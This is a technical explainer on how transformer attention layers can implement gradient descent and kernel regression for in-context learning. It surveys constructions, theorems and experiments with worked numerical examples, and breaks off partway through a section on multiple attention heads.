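# Transformers as implicit gradient descent: when repeated attention updates converge to kernel regression

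## Background: regression from a prompt, attention and kernels

A transformer is a neural network that passes a list of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers. Most large language models are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed, but a trained transformer can often handle a task that appears for the first time in its prompt. For example, if a prompt gives a few French words with their English translations and then one more French word, a language model will usually produce the missing translation. Predicting from examples in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

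One proposal is that a transformer's layers turn the examples in the prompt into a prediction by gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data through repeated small corrections. If so, a deep enough stack of layers should converge to kernel regression, a classical statistical predictor. The proposal is easiest to check where the correct answer has a formula, so most of the research uses regression (predicting a number from a vector) rather than language.

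### The task

A prompt contains n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), followed by a query x whose output is missing. Each x_i is a vector of d numbers, and each y_i is a single number. The same function f relates inputs to outputs throughout a prompt, perhaps with some noise, but f changes from one prompt to the next. The network therefore has to infer f from the examples, because it cannot store f in its weights.

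*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) and *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) both represent each example as one token, e_i = (x_i, y_i), with the output stacked under the input. The query's token is (x, 0), with a zero in the output slot. In these constructions, each layer updates the prediction for every token and subtracts the change from that token's output slot. An example's slot therefore holds the part of y_i still unexplained, while the query's slot, which began at zero, holds minus the prediction. Reversing the sign of the query's slot after the last layer gives the final prediction.

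Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) made this task popular with an experiment in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type, with 9.5 million weights, from scratch and only on regression prompts. Their prompts gave inputs and outputs separate tokens, which is a closer match to language. For each prompt they drew a fresh vector w of 20 random numbers and set y_i = w·x_i. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, solves these noiseless problems exactly once it has 20 examples.

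Memorisation cannot explain the result. Training used 32 million vectors w, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. Looking up the nearest example does not explain it either. When they fixed the sign of each coordinate so that all the examples lay in one corner of the input space, and placed the query elsewhere, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

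The network therefore does something close to linear regression, but several procedures reach the least-squares answer, and matching final outputs can't distinguish them. The network's errors on rescaled data are more informative. With inputs three times their usual size, the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58; with inputs a third of their usual size, it was 0.30. Rescaling w increased the error far less. Neither kind of rescaling would affect the accuracy of exact least squares on noiseless data. A procedure that takes a limited number of gradient steps, of a size tuned to the training inputs, would be sensitive to the scale of the inputs but much less to the scale of w. This pattern is suggestive at best, since a network might do badly on unfamiliar inputs for many other reasons. Garg and colleagues left open which algorithm the network uses, and much of the later work tries to identify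 it.

### Attention, with and without softmax

Information moves between tokens in the attention layers. From each token e_j the layer computes three vectors by matrix multiplication: a query vector W_Q e_j, a key vector W_K e_j and a value vector W_V e_j. (The query vector is a different thing from the query input x. Every token has one.) The inner product of token i's key with token j's query is a score,

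s_ij = (W_K e_i) · (W_Q e_j),

and it sets how much of token i's value the layer adds to token j. In linear attention the layer uses the scores as they are:

e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i s_ij W_V e_i.

P is one more weight matrix. The e_j on the right-hand side is the residual connection: the layer adds to the token and does not overwrite it. (The term is unrelated to the residuals of regression, which are the example outputs minus the current predictions.) Standard transformers use softmax attention, which first exponentiates the scores and then divides by their total:

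e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i a_ij W_V e_i,  with  a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_mj).

The weights a_ij are positive and add up to one, so each token receives a weighted average of values. In the set-up of Cheng and colleagues, the sums run over the examples only. The query's token therefore receives information from the examples but doesn't contribute to any average, which is appropriate because its output slot holds only a placeholder.

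Each layer of a full transformer usually has several such attention "heads" in parallel, followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately.

Linear attention has a second reading, older than the transformer. Because there is no softmax in the way, one can do the multiplications in a different order:

Σ_i s_ij W_V e_i = [ Σ_i (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)^T ] W_Q e_j.

The bracket is a matrix built entirely from the prompt, and it acts on the query vector as a layer of weights would. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that, apart from normalisation, this is formally the same as a design from the early 1990s in which one network, with ordinary "slow" weights, writes the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies the same algebra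 in reverse, starting from a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent changes the layer by adding products of error signals and training inputs, so the trained layer's response to a new input is its initial response plus an attention-like sum over the training data. The weights written by attention therefore have the same form as the weight changes made by gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues based their construction on this.

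### Least squares and one gradient step

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, least squares means choosing w to minimise the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)².

Gradient descent starts from some w, often zero, and repeatedly moves it a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

w ← w + (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i.

Each example changes w along its own input x_i, in proportion to its residual, and the step size η scales the total change. Take two examples with one-dimensional inputs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η = 0.2. The exact solution is w = 2. Starting from w = 0, the first three steps give w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the predictions for a query x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. With a much larger η, the steps would overshoot and possibly never converge.

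After a single step from w = 0 the prediction for the query is

(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x),

the example outputs weighted by inner products, which is a sum that one linear attention layer can compute.

### Kernels and the functions they define

Linear models cannot follow a curve. Kernel methods keep most of the algebra and replace the inner product x_i·x with another measure of similarity, k(x_i, x). Not every measure will do. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give the standard definition: a kernel is a symmetric function for which

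Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

for any choice of points x_i and numbers c_i. Equivalently, the kernel matrix K, the n-by-n table with entries k(x_i, x_j), never has a negative eigenvalue. The plain inner product is a kernel. So is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2h²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 at a rate set by the bandwidth h. So is the exponential kernel exp(x·x'/h²), which differs from the Gaussian only by a constant factor when all inputs have length one. An inner product with its negative values cut to zero, as in the "ReLU attention" that some researchers study, looks just as harmless and is not a kernel.

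With one argument fixed at x_i, a kernel becomes a function of the other, k(·, x_i). For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centred on x_i. All weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The inner product in this space gives the value of a function f at any point x through f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. The squared norm of f = Σ_i α_i k(·, x_i) is α^T K α, and with a Gaussian kernel a small norm corresponds to a smooth function.

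This space can have infinitely many dimensions, which makes a search for the best-fitting function in it look hopeless. A short argument, known as the representer theorem, reduces the search to n numbers. Split any candidate f into two parts, one that is a weighted sum of the bumps at the examples and one perpendicular to all of those bumps. The value of the perpendicular part at x_i is its inner product with k(·, x_i), which is zero. That part therefore changes none of the fitted values and only adds to the norm. Anyone who wants a good fit with a small norm should drop it, and what remains is

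f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x).

This is convenient for transformers because the prompt already supplies one token per example. The network can store and update each example's coefficient in that example's token, and it never needs to represent the function itself.

### Smoothing, interpolation and ridge regression

Three predictors have similar names, and the rest of this report depends on the differences between them. Below, k_x is the list of similarities between the query and the n examples, and y is the list of example outputs.

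Kernel interpolation finds the function of smallest norm that passes through every example. The conditions f(x_i) = y_i give the linear system Kα = y, so when K is invertible the prediction is k_x^T K^-1 y.

Kernel ridge regression minimises (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ_0 ‖f‖², which trades some error on the training points for a smaller norm. The prediction at x is k_x^T (K + λI)^-1 y, with λ = nλ_0. Papers differ on whether λ includes the factor n, which often causes confusion when comparing them.

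Kernel smoothing solves no system at all. It averages the example outputs, weighted by similarity to the query:

Σ_i k(x_i, x) y_i / Σ_i k(x_i, x).

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, or often just "kernel regression", a label that many machine-learning authors reserve for the ridge formula. The word "kernel" also varies in meaning, as Kanagawa and colleagues warn, because the similarity functions used for smoothing need not satisfy the inequality above.

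Two examples are enough to distinguish the three. Let the inputs be single numbers, with output 3 at x = 0 and output 0 at x = 1, and let k(x, x') = 2^(−(x − x')²), a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set so that similarity is 1/2 at distance 1. The kernel matrix then has 1 in each diagonal entry and 1/2 in each off-diagonal entry.

For a query at x = 0, the similarities are 1 and 1/2, and smoothing gives (1 × 3 + 1/2 × 0) / (3/2) = 2, although the prompt contains the correct output at that point, 3. Interpolation first solves α_1 + α_2/2 = 3 and α_1/2 + α_2 = 0, which gives α_1 = 4 and α_2 = −2, and then predicts 4 × 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 3. The table repeats the calculation for two more queries and adds ridge regression with λ = 1/2, whose coefficients are 2.25 and −0.75.

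| Query x | Similarities to the examples | Smoothing | Interpolation | Ridge, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/16 and 1/2 | 0.33 | −0.75 | −0.23 |

Smoothing misses both examples because each one affects the prediction at the other, and its predictions are averages that always stay between 0 and 3. Interpolation uses a negative coefficient to cancel this effect. At x = 2 it continues the downward trend to −0.75, which may or may not be right. Ridge regression gives up an exact fit for a flatter function. It misses the examples by 1.125 and 0.375, but the squared norm of its function is about 3.9, against 12 for the interpolant. If the examples were far apart, K would be close to the identity matrix and smoothing would fit them too. Smoothing's errors here come from the overlap between examples, which multiplying by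 K^-1 corrects.

A single softmax attention layer belongs in the smoothing column. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses the identity ½‖a − b‖² = 1 − a·b, which holds for vectors a and b of length one, to show that softmax weights on such vectors are exactly Gaussian smoothing weights, with the square root of the softmax temperature as the bandwidth. *Cubit* (2026) contrasts this with ridge regression, noting that attention adapts its weights to each query "without solving a global system". Dropping the softmax denominator leaves Σ_i k(x_i, x) y_i, which is the interpolation formula with the identity matrix in place of K^-1. *Test-time regression* (2025) classes this unnormalised version as "suboptimal" kernel regression. On the two examples above, the unnormalised version predicts 3, 1.5 and 0.19.

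Von Oswald and colleagues agree that a single attention layer smooths, but they call the smoothing view limited because it considers only one layer. Several layers in a row can keep correcting the outputs and so gradually reduce a kernel regression loss. On their account, additional layers have to close the gap between the smoothing column and the interpolation column.

### Why ridge regression is the natural target

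Ridge regression also has a Bayesian meaning. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances that a kernel k supplies. Suppose f is a draw from such a process with mean zero, and each y_i is f(x_i) plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Given the examples, the expected value of f at the query is then

k_x^T (K + σ²I)^-1 y,

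which is the ridge prediction with λ = σ². Kanagawa and colleagues credit the equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970). Without noise the same expectation is the interpolation formula.

The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction one could make from the examples, so it gives experimenters a benchmark that no predictor can beat on average. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, chose Gaussian-process prompts as their test case partly because the posterior mean has an explicit formula. But training on such prompts minimises squared error, so any network with enough capacity and training should approach the ridge prediction, whatever it computes internally. Close agreement with the formula is therefore evidence that training succeeded, while evidence for gradient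 descent has to come from the weights, the intermediate layers or the behaviour on unusual prompts.

The linear prompts of Garg and colleagues are a special case, since a normally distributed w makes f a Gaussian process with the inner product as its kernel. In a test relevant to λ, they took a network trained on noiseless data and added noise of variance 1 to the example outputs in its prompts. Ridge regression would then have been the best predictor, but the network mostly kept tracking plain least squares. Its error even jumped, as the error of least squares does, when the number of examples was close to the number of dimensions. At least in that network, training had fixed how closely its predictions followed the examples, and noise in the prompt did not change this.

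## One linear attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the weights w, but an attention layer has nowhere to store w and can only add a vector to each token. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this with a little algebra, then give explicit attention weights that carry out one exact gradient step.

### Changing the targets instead of the weights

Write W for the model's weights as a row, so that Wx is the prediction w·x. A gradient step replaces W with W + ΔW. Regrouping the terms of the loss after the step gives

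L(W + ΔW) = (1/2n) Σ_i ((W + ΔW)x_i − y_i)² = (1/2n) Σ_i (Wx_i − (y_i − ΔWx_i))².

The last expression is the loss of the old weights on new targets, y_i − ΔWx_i. The residual is the same whether we raise the prediction at an example by ΔWx_i or lower its target by that amount. A layer that subtracts ΔWx_i from every example's output slot therefore has the effect of a gradient step without changing W.

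This form also allows successive steps. If W starts at zero and stays there, the slots hold the residuals after one layer. A gradient step from zero on those residuals equals the next step of ordinary gradient descent, taken from ΔW on the original outputs.

### The attention weights

A token has d input entries and one output entry, so the attention matrices have d + 1 rows and columns. In blocks, with a semicolon between rows, von Oswald and colleagues choose

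W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0],  W_V = [0, 0; W_0, −1],

and make P equal to η/n times the identity matrix. W_0 is the starting point of gradient descent. Setting it to zero leaves little to multiply out. The key vector of example i is (x_i, 0) and the query vector of token j is (x_j, 0), so their score is x_i·x_j. The value vector of example i is (0, −y_i). Putting these into the formula for linear attention gives

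(x_j, y_j) ← (x_j, y_j) + (η/n) Σ_i (x_i·x_j) (0, −y_i) = (x_j, y_j − (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j)).

The first gradient step from W = 0 is ΔW = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i^T, so the layer subtracts ΔWx_j from the output slot and leaves the input unchanged.

The same subtraction leaves −ΔWx in the query's output slot, so the network has to reverse the sign at the end. If W_0 is not zero, the query's slot has to start at −W_0x, and the extra block in W_V turns each y_i into a residual before the layer uses it.

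Below, two identical layers with η = 0.2 process the two examples from the previous section, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a query at x = 3.

| Token | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second example | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |

With the sign reversed, the query's slot gives 3 and then 4.5, the same predictions that gradient descent on w gave.

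The step size is in P, but it could be in another weight matrix. The output depends only on the products P W_V and W_K^T W_Q, so multiplying the first by any nonzero number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Either way, training fixes η/n at one value for all prompts, so the layer cannot adjust the step size for an unusual prompt.

Leaving the query's token out of the sum makes no difference in the first layer when W_0 = 0, because the query's value vector is zero. From the second layer on, that vector is no longer zero, so including the token would change the gradient descent step.

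### Trained layers against the construction

These weights show that a linear attention layer can implement a gradient step. To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer from small random weights. Each prompt had 10 examples with inputs of dimension 10. They drew each input entry uniformly from between −1 and 1, drew a new w from a normal distribution for each prompt, and used it to compute the outputs without noise. Each training step used 2,048 new prompts.

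Their control was the constructed layer, which has one free number, η. They chose η by line search to minimize the average loss over 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, they compared the two layers' predictions and sensitivities (the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query input). Both layers are linear in the query, so the sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the prompt. The two layers had the same loss and nearly the same predictions, and the cosine similarity between their fitted weight vectors was almost 1.

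After a correction for the arbitrary scale between the two matrix products, the trained attention matrices visibly resembled the constructed ones, and a layer whose weights were the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. For a layer this simple, the match in weights is little extra evidence beyond the match in predictions, because the output is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, and two polynomials that agree on all prompts must have the same coefficients.

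The tests on unfamiliar data are more informative, because training did not reward the layer for behaving like gradient descent there. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, the trained layer's loss rose with that of the control, whose step size was now too large. The two losses also stayed close when w was larger than in training, when the inputs followed normal, exponential or Laplace distributions, and when they applied the layer repeatedly with a damped step.

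### Which gradient step, and why

How surprising is this result? A look at everything a linear attention layer could compute suggests that much of it follows from the architecture. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, multiply out the prediction for arbitrary weights and get four terms. One depends on the outputs only through Σ_i y_i², which does not change when every output changes sign, so it cannot help to predict y. Another does not involve the outputs at all, and a third uses the inputs only along a single fixed direction. The remaining term is

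x^T A (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

where A is a matrix in the attention weights. This is the prediction after one gradient step from zero, with A in place of the step size. A matrix in this role is called a preconditioner, and it allows steps of different lengths in different directions. A linear attention layer that does anything useful with a regression prompt is therefore almost bound to take a preconditioned gradient step. What remains open is which A training selects, and three groups answered that in 2023.

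In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) draw the inputs and w from standard normal distributions and add noise of variance σ² to the outputs. They prove that every set of weights with the lowest possible expected loss implements one plain gradient step, so A is a multiple of the identity.

The ideal weight vector for a prompt is the ridge regression solution with λ = σ². No linear attention layer can produce it, because it involves the inverse of Σ_i x_i x_i^T + σ²I and the layer computes only a polynomial. The proof writes the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weight vector and the ridge solution. Mahankali and colleagues then show that replacing the ridge solution in this expression with a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i changes the loss only by another constant. The best layer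 therefore outputs that multiple exactly, which the construction can do.

The replacement works because of two symmetries in the data. Prompts with all outputs reversed in sign are equally likely, which removes many terms from the averages. Prompts with all inputs rotated are equally likely too, which forces the matrices that remain to be multiples of the identity. The step size is the ratio of two of these multiples, and working out the averages gives

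η/n = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

Noise in the outputs only shortens the gradient step, without changing its direction. With the same noise, ridge regression would shrink the estimated weights by different amounts in different directions, and most in those where the examples provide the least information.

This formula also shows how limited a single step is. Without noise, the best step leaves (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always predicting zero. For 10 examples in 10 dimensions that is 11/21, or about half, on problems that least squares solves exactly. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions it is 0.34, while the 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006, so that network must compute something other than one gradient step.

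Plain gradient descent does worse still when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs. With many examples, (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i approaches Cw, so one plain step fits a multiple of Cw when the right answer is w. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treat this case, with normally distributed inputs of covariance C, a standard normal w and no noise. They prove that the loss is at its global minimum when

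A = ((1 + 1/n) C + (tr C / n) I)^-1,

where tr C is the sum of the input variances. With many examples A approaches C^-1, which undoes the distortion. With few examples the second term matters and holds back the steps in directions where the inputs hardly vary. Take two directions with variances 10 and 0.1, and 20 examples. C^-1 would use step sizes of 0.1 and 10, and the optimal A uses about 0.09 and 1.6. If all variances equal one, A is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, which is the noiseless step size of Mahankali and colleagues again.

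Mahankali and colleagues also prove a theorem for inputs of covariance C, in which the preconditioner is an exact multiple of C^-1. Their result differs from that of Ahn and colleagues because they draw w with covariance C^-1, so every direction contributes equally to the outputs, however little the inputs vary along it. Ahn and colleagues draw w from a standard normal, so low-variance directions contribute little, and long steps along them would mostly amplify sampling error.

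A third theorem by Mahankali and colleagues replaces the linear function behind the prompts with a nonlinear one, for instance a random neural network of any depth. The theorem requires that the function's distribution stay the same when its inputs are rotated or its sign is reversed. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression, although linear regression is now the wrong model. This supports the view that the result is due in large part to the architecture, because the layer cannot use the nonlinear structure and the best it can do is take the same step with a different η.

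### Does training get there?

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum of the expected loss over all prompts. They use the same data distribution as Ahn and colleagues and obtain the same matrix A. The theorem requires small starting weights of a particular form, in which the blocks of the attention matrices that the gradient step does not need are already zero, so training only has to find A. Experiments by von Oswald and colleagues started from ordinary random weights, and their results suggest that this restriction is not essential. Some of their runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly fell, but adding a second attention head to the layer removed these delays.

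Zhang and colleagues also use their explicit formula for the trained layer to work out where it fails. If training prompts had n examples and a test prompt has m, the layer's error beyond that of the best linear predictor is of order 1/m + 1/n². The layer divides by the actual number of examples in the prompt, but the 1/n² term remains however long the test prompt is, because A still shrinks predictions by the amount that suited n examples. For a layer trained on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with standard normal inputs, the prediction approaches 10/21 of the correct value as the test prompt grows.

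A change in the inputs causes larger errors than a change in w. If all inputs in a prompt are three times their usual size, the outputs also triple, which makes each product y_i x_i, and therefore the fitted w, nine times larger. If w changes instead, the fitted vector scales with it. The network of Garg and colleagues showed the same asymmetry, though its errors on large inputs were far smaller than a single fixed step would give. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on prompts with many different covariances does not fix the problem for the linear layer, because no single matrix A suits them all. In their experiments, large transformers with softmax and MLPs coped better, especially after such varied training, so those networks must be doing something that a single fixed preconditioner cannot.

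All these theorems assume an unlimited supply of training prompts, each with its own w. Lu and colleagues calculate the effect of a finite supply in the limit of large d. Some of their derivations are heuristic, but the results match simulations. The layer has about d² weights that matter, so the number of training prompts has to grow like d². At exactly d² prompts, a layer trained without regularisation can just fit them all, including their chance variation, and its error on new prompts diverges. The error falls again as the number of prompts increases further.

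The number of different vectors w in the training set has a separate effect. When there are fewer than about d, the layer does much better on training tasks than on new ones, a sign that it has partly memorised the training tasks. Beyond d, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training tasks. A memoriser that is optimal when every prompt repeats a training task would need a number of training tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

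Von Oswald and colleagues trained their 10-dimensional layer on fixed sets of 128 to 8,192 tasks. The layer did not match gradient descent with the smallest sets, but the match was almost perfect with more than 2,048 tasks. Their smallest set is close to d² = 100, where Lu and colleagues predict the largest error. So the architecture makes some kind of preconditioned step likely, but learning the right one requires enough varied training data.

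### Softmax attention

Everything so far leaves out the softmax. When von Oswald and colleagues restored it, a single attention head could not match one gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights they tried. For a small attention score s, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s. The s term gives the gradient step, and the 1 adds an unwanted average of all the example outputs. Two heads can remove this average by subtraction, since (1 + s) − (1 − s) = 2s. A trained layer with two heads came much closer to gradient descent, though it still didn't match it fully, and its weights showed this kind of cancellation.

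*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports the same pattern in layers with many softmax heads. Training divides the heads into a positive and a negative group, and their key-query matrices become diagonal, as in the construction for linear attention. These layers also outperformed linear attention on prompts longer than those used in training.

With very long prompts, the difference between softmax and linear attention disappears. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this to extend the convergence proof for linear attention to a softmax layer. For normally distributed inputs, the difference disappears because weighting the inputs by exp(x_i·a) moves their mean from zero to Ca, where C is their covariance matrix. The softmax average of the outputs w·x_i therefore approaches w·Ca, which is linear in the query because a is a linear function of the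 query. With a few dozen examples, the average is much noisier, so the approximation is poor.

### Inputs and outputs in separate tokens

The other simplification is that x_i and y_i share a token. When they arrive in separate tokens, as in language, a single attention layer of the kind above cannot multiply them.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), concurrent with the work of von Oswald and colleagues, shows how to build a gradient step in a standard transformer with softmax and MLPs when x_i and y_i are in separate tokens. The step is built from simple operations that each fit into one layer: moving numbers between tokens, multiplying, and adding or rescaling. A step on a single example takes nine of these operations. The network copies x_i into the token of y_i, computes w·x_i, subtracts y_i and multiplies by x_i. It then writes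 out w, adds a term for weight decay, forms the new w, moves it to the query's token and multiplies it by the query. The multiplications rely on the curvature of the MLP's activation function, which makes f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) approximately proportional to ab when a and b are small.

This design keeps w in the tokens and uses nine layers to process one example, whereas linear attention handles all the examples in one layer. It proves that an ordinary transformer can perform gradient descent, but nobody has shown that training finds these weights. The one-layer softmax transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained were closer to one gradient step than to the other methods they compared, but still not close in absolute terms.

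Von Oswald and colleagues propose a more efficient solution, in which one attention layer joins each input to its output and the next layer takes the gradient step. Each token includes a code for its position. The first layer's weights match each token to the code for the next position, so the layer copies the next token's content into the current token.

To see whether training finds this arrangement, they trained a network of two attention layers on prompts with alternating input and output tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, as expected if the first layer is used for copying. Training took about ten times as long as with tokens that each joined an input to its output. They also measured how strongly each token's content after the first layer depended on the original tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the dependence on the next token rose sharply, while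 the dependence on all others stayed low. The copying layer had to use softmax, because training failed when both layers were linear.

The timing fits the copying explanation well, though von Oswald and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the evidence comes from small networks on one task. In a left-to-right language model, a token has no access to the one after it, so the copying would have to go the other way, from the input forward into the output's token.

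## Kernel attention as gradient descent on functions

A stack of linear attention layers makes predictions that are linear in the query, regardless of depth. To fit a nonlinear function, the network needs a nonlinear operation, either in an MLP that transforms the inputs before attention or in the attention scores themselves.

### Features from an MLP

Von Oswald and colleagues used an MLP. It replaces each input x_i with a list of features m(x_i), and a linear attention layer then takes a gradient step on the linear model W m(x). Their linear construction carries over with m(x_i) in place of x_i. After one step from W = 0, the prediction is

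(η/n) Σ_i y_i m(x_i)·m(x).

The inner product m(x_i)·m(x) is a kernel, so a stack with one MLP at the bottom and only attention layers above it can perform gradient descent on a kernel regression problem.

One experiment tested a single gradient step on sine waves. Each prompt had 10 examples of y = a sin(x + ρ), with its own amplitude a and phase ρ. The network turned each token into 40 numbers, passed them through an MLP and made its prediction with one linear attention layer. A control network used attention weights fixed to the gradient-step construction, and only the layers before attention were trained. The two networks made nearly the same predictions, both before and after the attention layer.

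The MLP processes whole tokens, so an example's features can depend on its output y_i, whereas a kernel compares only inputs. With a finite number p of features, the kernel matrix K has rank at most p, so no number of gradient steps can fit more than p arbitrary outputs exactly.

### A kernel in place of the inner product

Cheng and colleagues put the kernel into the attention layer itself, which removes this limit because some kernels correspond to infinitely many features. Their layer is

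e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i k(W_K e_i, W_Q e_j) W_V e_i,

with the sum running over the examples. It carries out functional gradient descent, in which the thing that changes at each step is a whole function f.

Take the loss L(f) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)², and move f a small distance t in the direction of another function g. The loss then changes at the rate

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) g(x_i) = ⟨g, Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) k(·, x_i)⟩.

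The equality uses the rule that g(x_i) is the inner product of g with the bump k(·, x_i). Among all functions g of a given norm, the one that lowers the loss fastest points directly away from the sum on the right. A gradient step is therefore

f_{l+1}(x) = f_l(x) + η Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) k(x, x_i).

Each step adds a bump centred on every example x_i, scaled by the residual at x_i and the step size η, which includes the factor 1/n from the previous section. Each bump also changes the function at neighbouring inputs. A narrow spike at x_i would reduce the error there too, but it has a large norm, so it is not the direction of steepest descent.

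The attention weights from the linear construction, with W_0 = 0, also produce this update. The layer again leaves the inputs alone and changes each output slot r_j to

r_j ← r_j − η Σ_i k(x_i, x_j) r_i.

This matches the functional step if each example's slot holds its current residual, which we can check by placing a query at x_i. The query and the example then have the same input, so every layer subtracts the same amount from both slots. The example's slot started at y_i and the query's at zero, so they always differ by y_i. If the query's slot holds −f_l(x_i), the example's slot must hold y_i − f_l(x_i), the residual that the next layer needs.

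The background section compared smoothing with interpolation on two examples, one with output 3 at x = 0 and the other with output 0 at x = 1, using the kernel 2^(−(x − x')²). Below, two layers with η = 1 process the same examples and a query at x = 2.

| Output slot | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at x = 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Example at x = 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
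| Query at x = 2 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.56 |

The first layer adds a bump of height 3 at x = 0. The bump fits the first example but raises the prediction at the second to 1.5, which leaves a residual of −1.5. The second layer adds a negative bump at x = 1, which moves the prediction for the query from 0.19 to −0.56, closer to the −0.75 given by kernel interpolation. The two bumps now have coefficients 3 and −1.5, approaching the interpolation coefficients 4 and −2. Each coefficient is η times the sum of the residuals that its example's slot has held, and no token stores it.

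With the plain inner product as the kernel, the procedure reduces to ordinary gradient descent. If f_l(x) = w_l·x, the update becomes

f_{l+1}(x) = (w_l + η Σ_i (y_i − w_l·x_i) x_i)·x,

so w follows the same path as in linear regression. With the exponential kernel, the layer is softmax attention without its denominator. Restoring the denominator divides each token's update by that token's total similarity to the examples. As Yan and colleagues note, this work left open whether a standard softmax transformer can run a solver that provably converges. ReLU attention fits the formula for the layer, but its similarity function is not a kernel, so there is no function space in which the layer performs gradient descent.

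### Matching the kernel to the data

The accuracy of the final prediction depends on how well the kernel suits the data. Suppose each prompt's function is drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k, the outputs are noiseless, and attention uses the same k. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for small enough η, the prediction then converges to the optimal one, the posterior mean k_x^T K^-1 y, as the number of layers grows. With only a few layers, however, a different attention function may come closer to the optimal prediction.

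Experiments testing the result used outputs generated from Gaussian processes with three similarity functions: the inner product, the inner product with negative values set to zero (ReLU), and the exponential. The ReLU function can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which cannot be a covariance matrix, so the experiments replaced the eigenvalues with their absolute values. For each kind of data, networks with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention were trained on inputs of dimension 5. One set of runs used 3 layers and varied the number of examples from 2 upwards. Another used ReLU and exponential data and varied the depth from 1 to 8 layers, with either 6 or 14 examples.

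Excluding softmax, the attention type that matched the data was the most accurate. On exponential data, softmax outperformed the matching exponential attention in shallow networks with many examples. With 3 layers, softmax was more accurate for prompts of 6 or more examples. With 14 examples, the gap was very small at 6 or more layers, and with 6 examples, exponential attention was the most accurate at 5 or more layers. The theorem predicts that exponential attention will approach the optimum as layers are added. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses small numbers of examples less effectively.

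ReLU attention worked best on ReLU data but still performed much worse than the optimal predictor at every depth. Attention uses the matrix without the eigenvalue correction applied for the optimal predictor. When η is positive, the constructed update increases the residual in any direction with a negative eigenvalue.

The experiments give better evidence that matching the kernel helps than that the networks run the exact algorithm. Many procedures that use K repeatedly would benefit from having the right K, and the networks could also change the inputs from layer to layer, which the construction does not do.

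### Several heads, several kernels

A single attention function has to be chosen before training, which is awkward if nobody knows the right kernel. Adding heads gives some flexibility, because the outputs of heads add up and so do kernels. If head s uses the kernel k_s and first multiplies the inputs by a matrix G_s, the layer as a whole performs functional gradient descent with

k(u, v) = Σ_s k_s(G_s u, G_s v).

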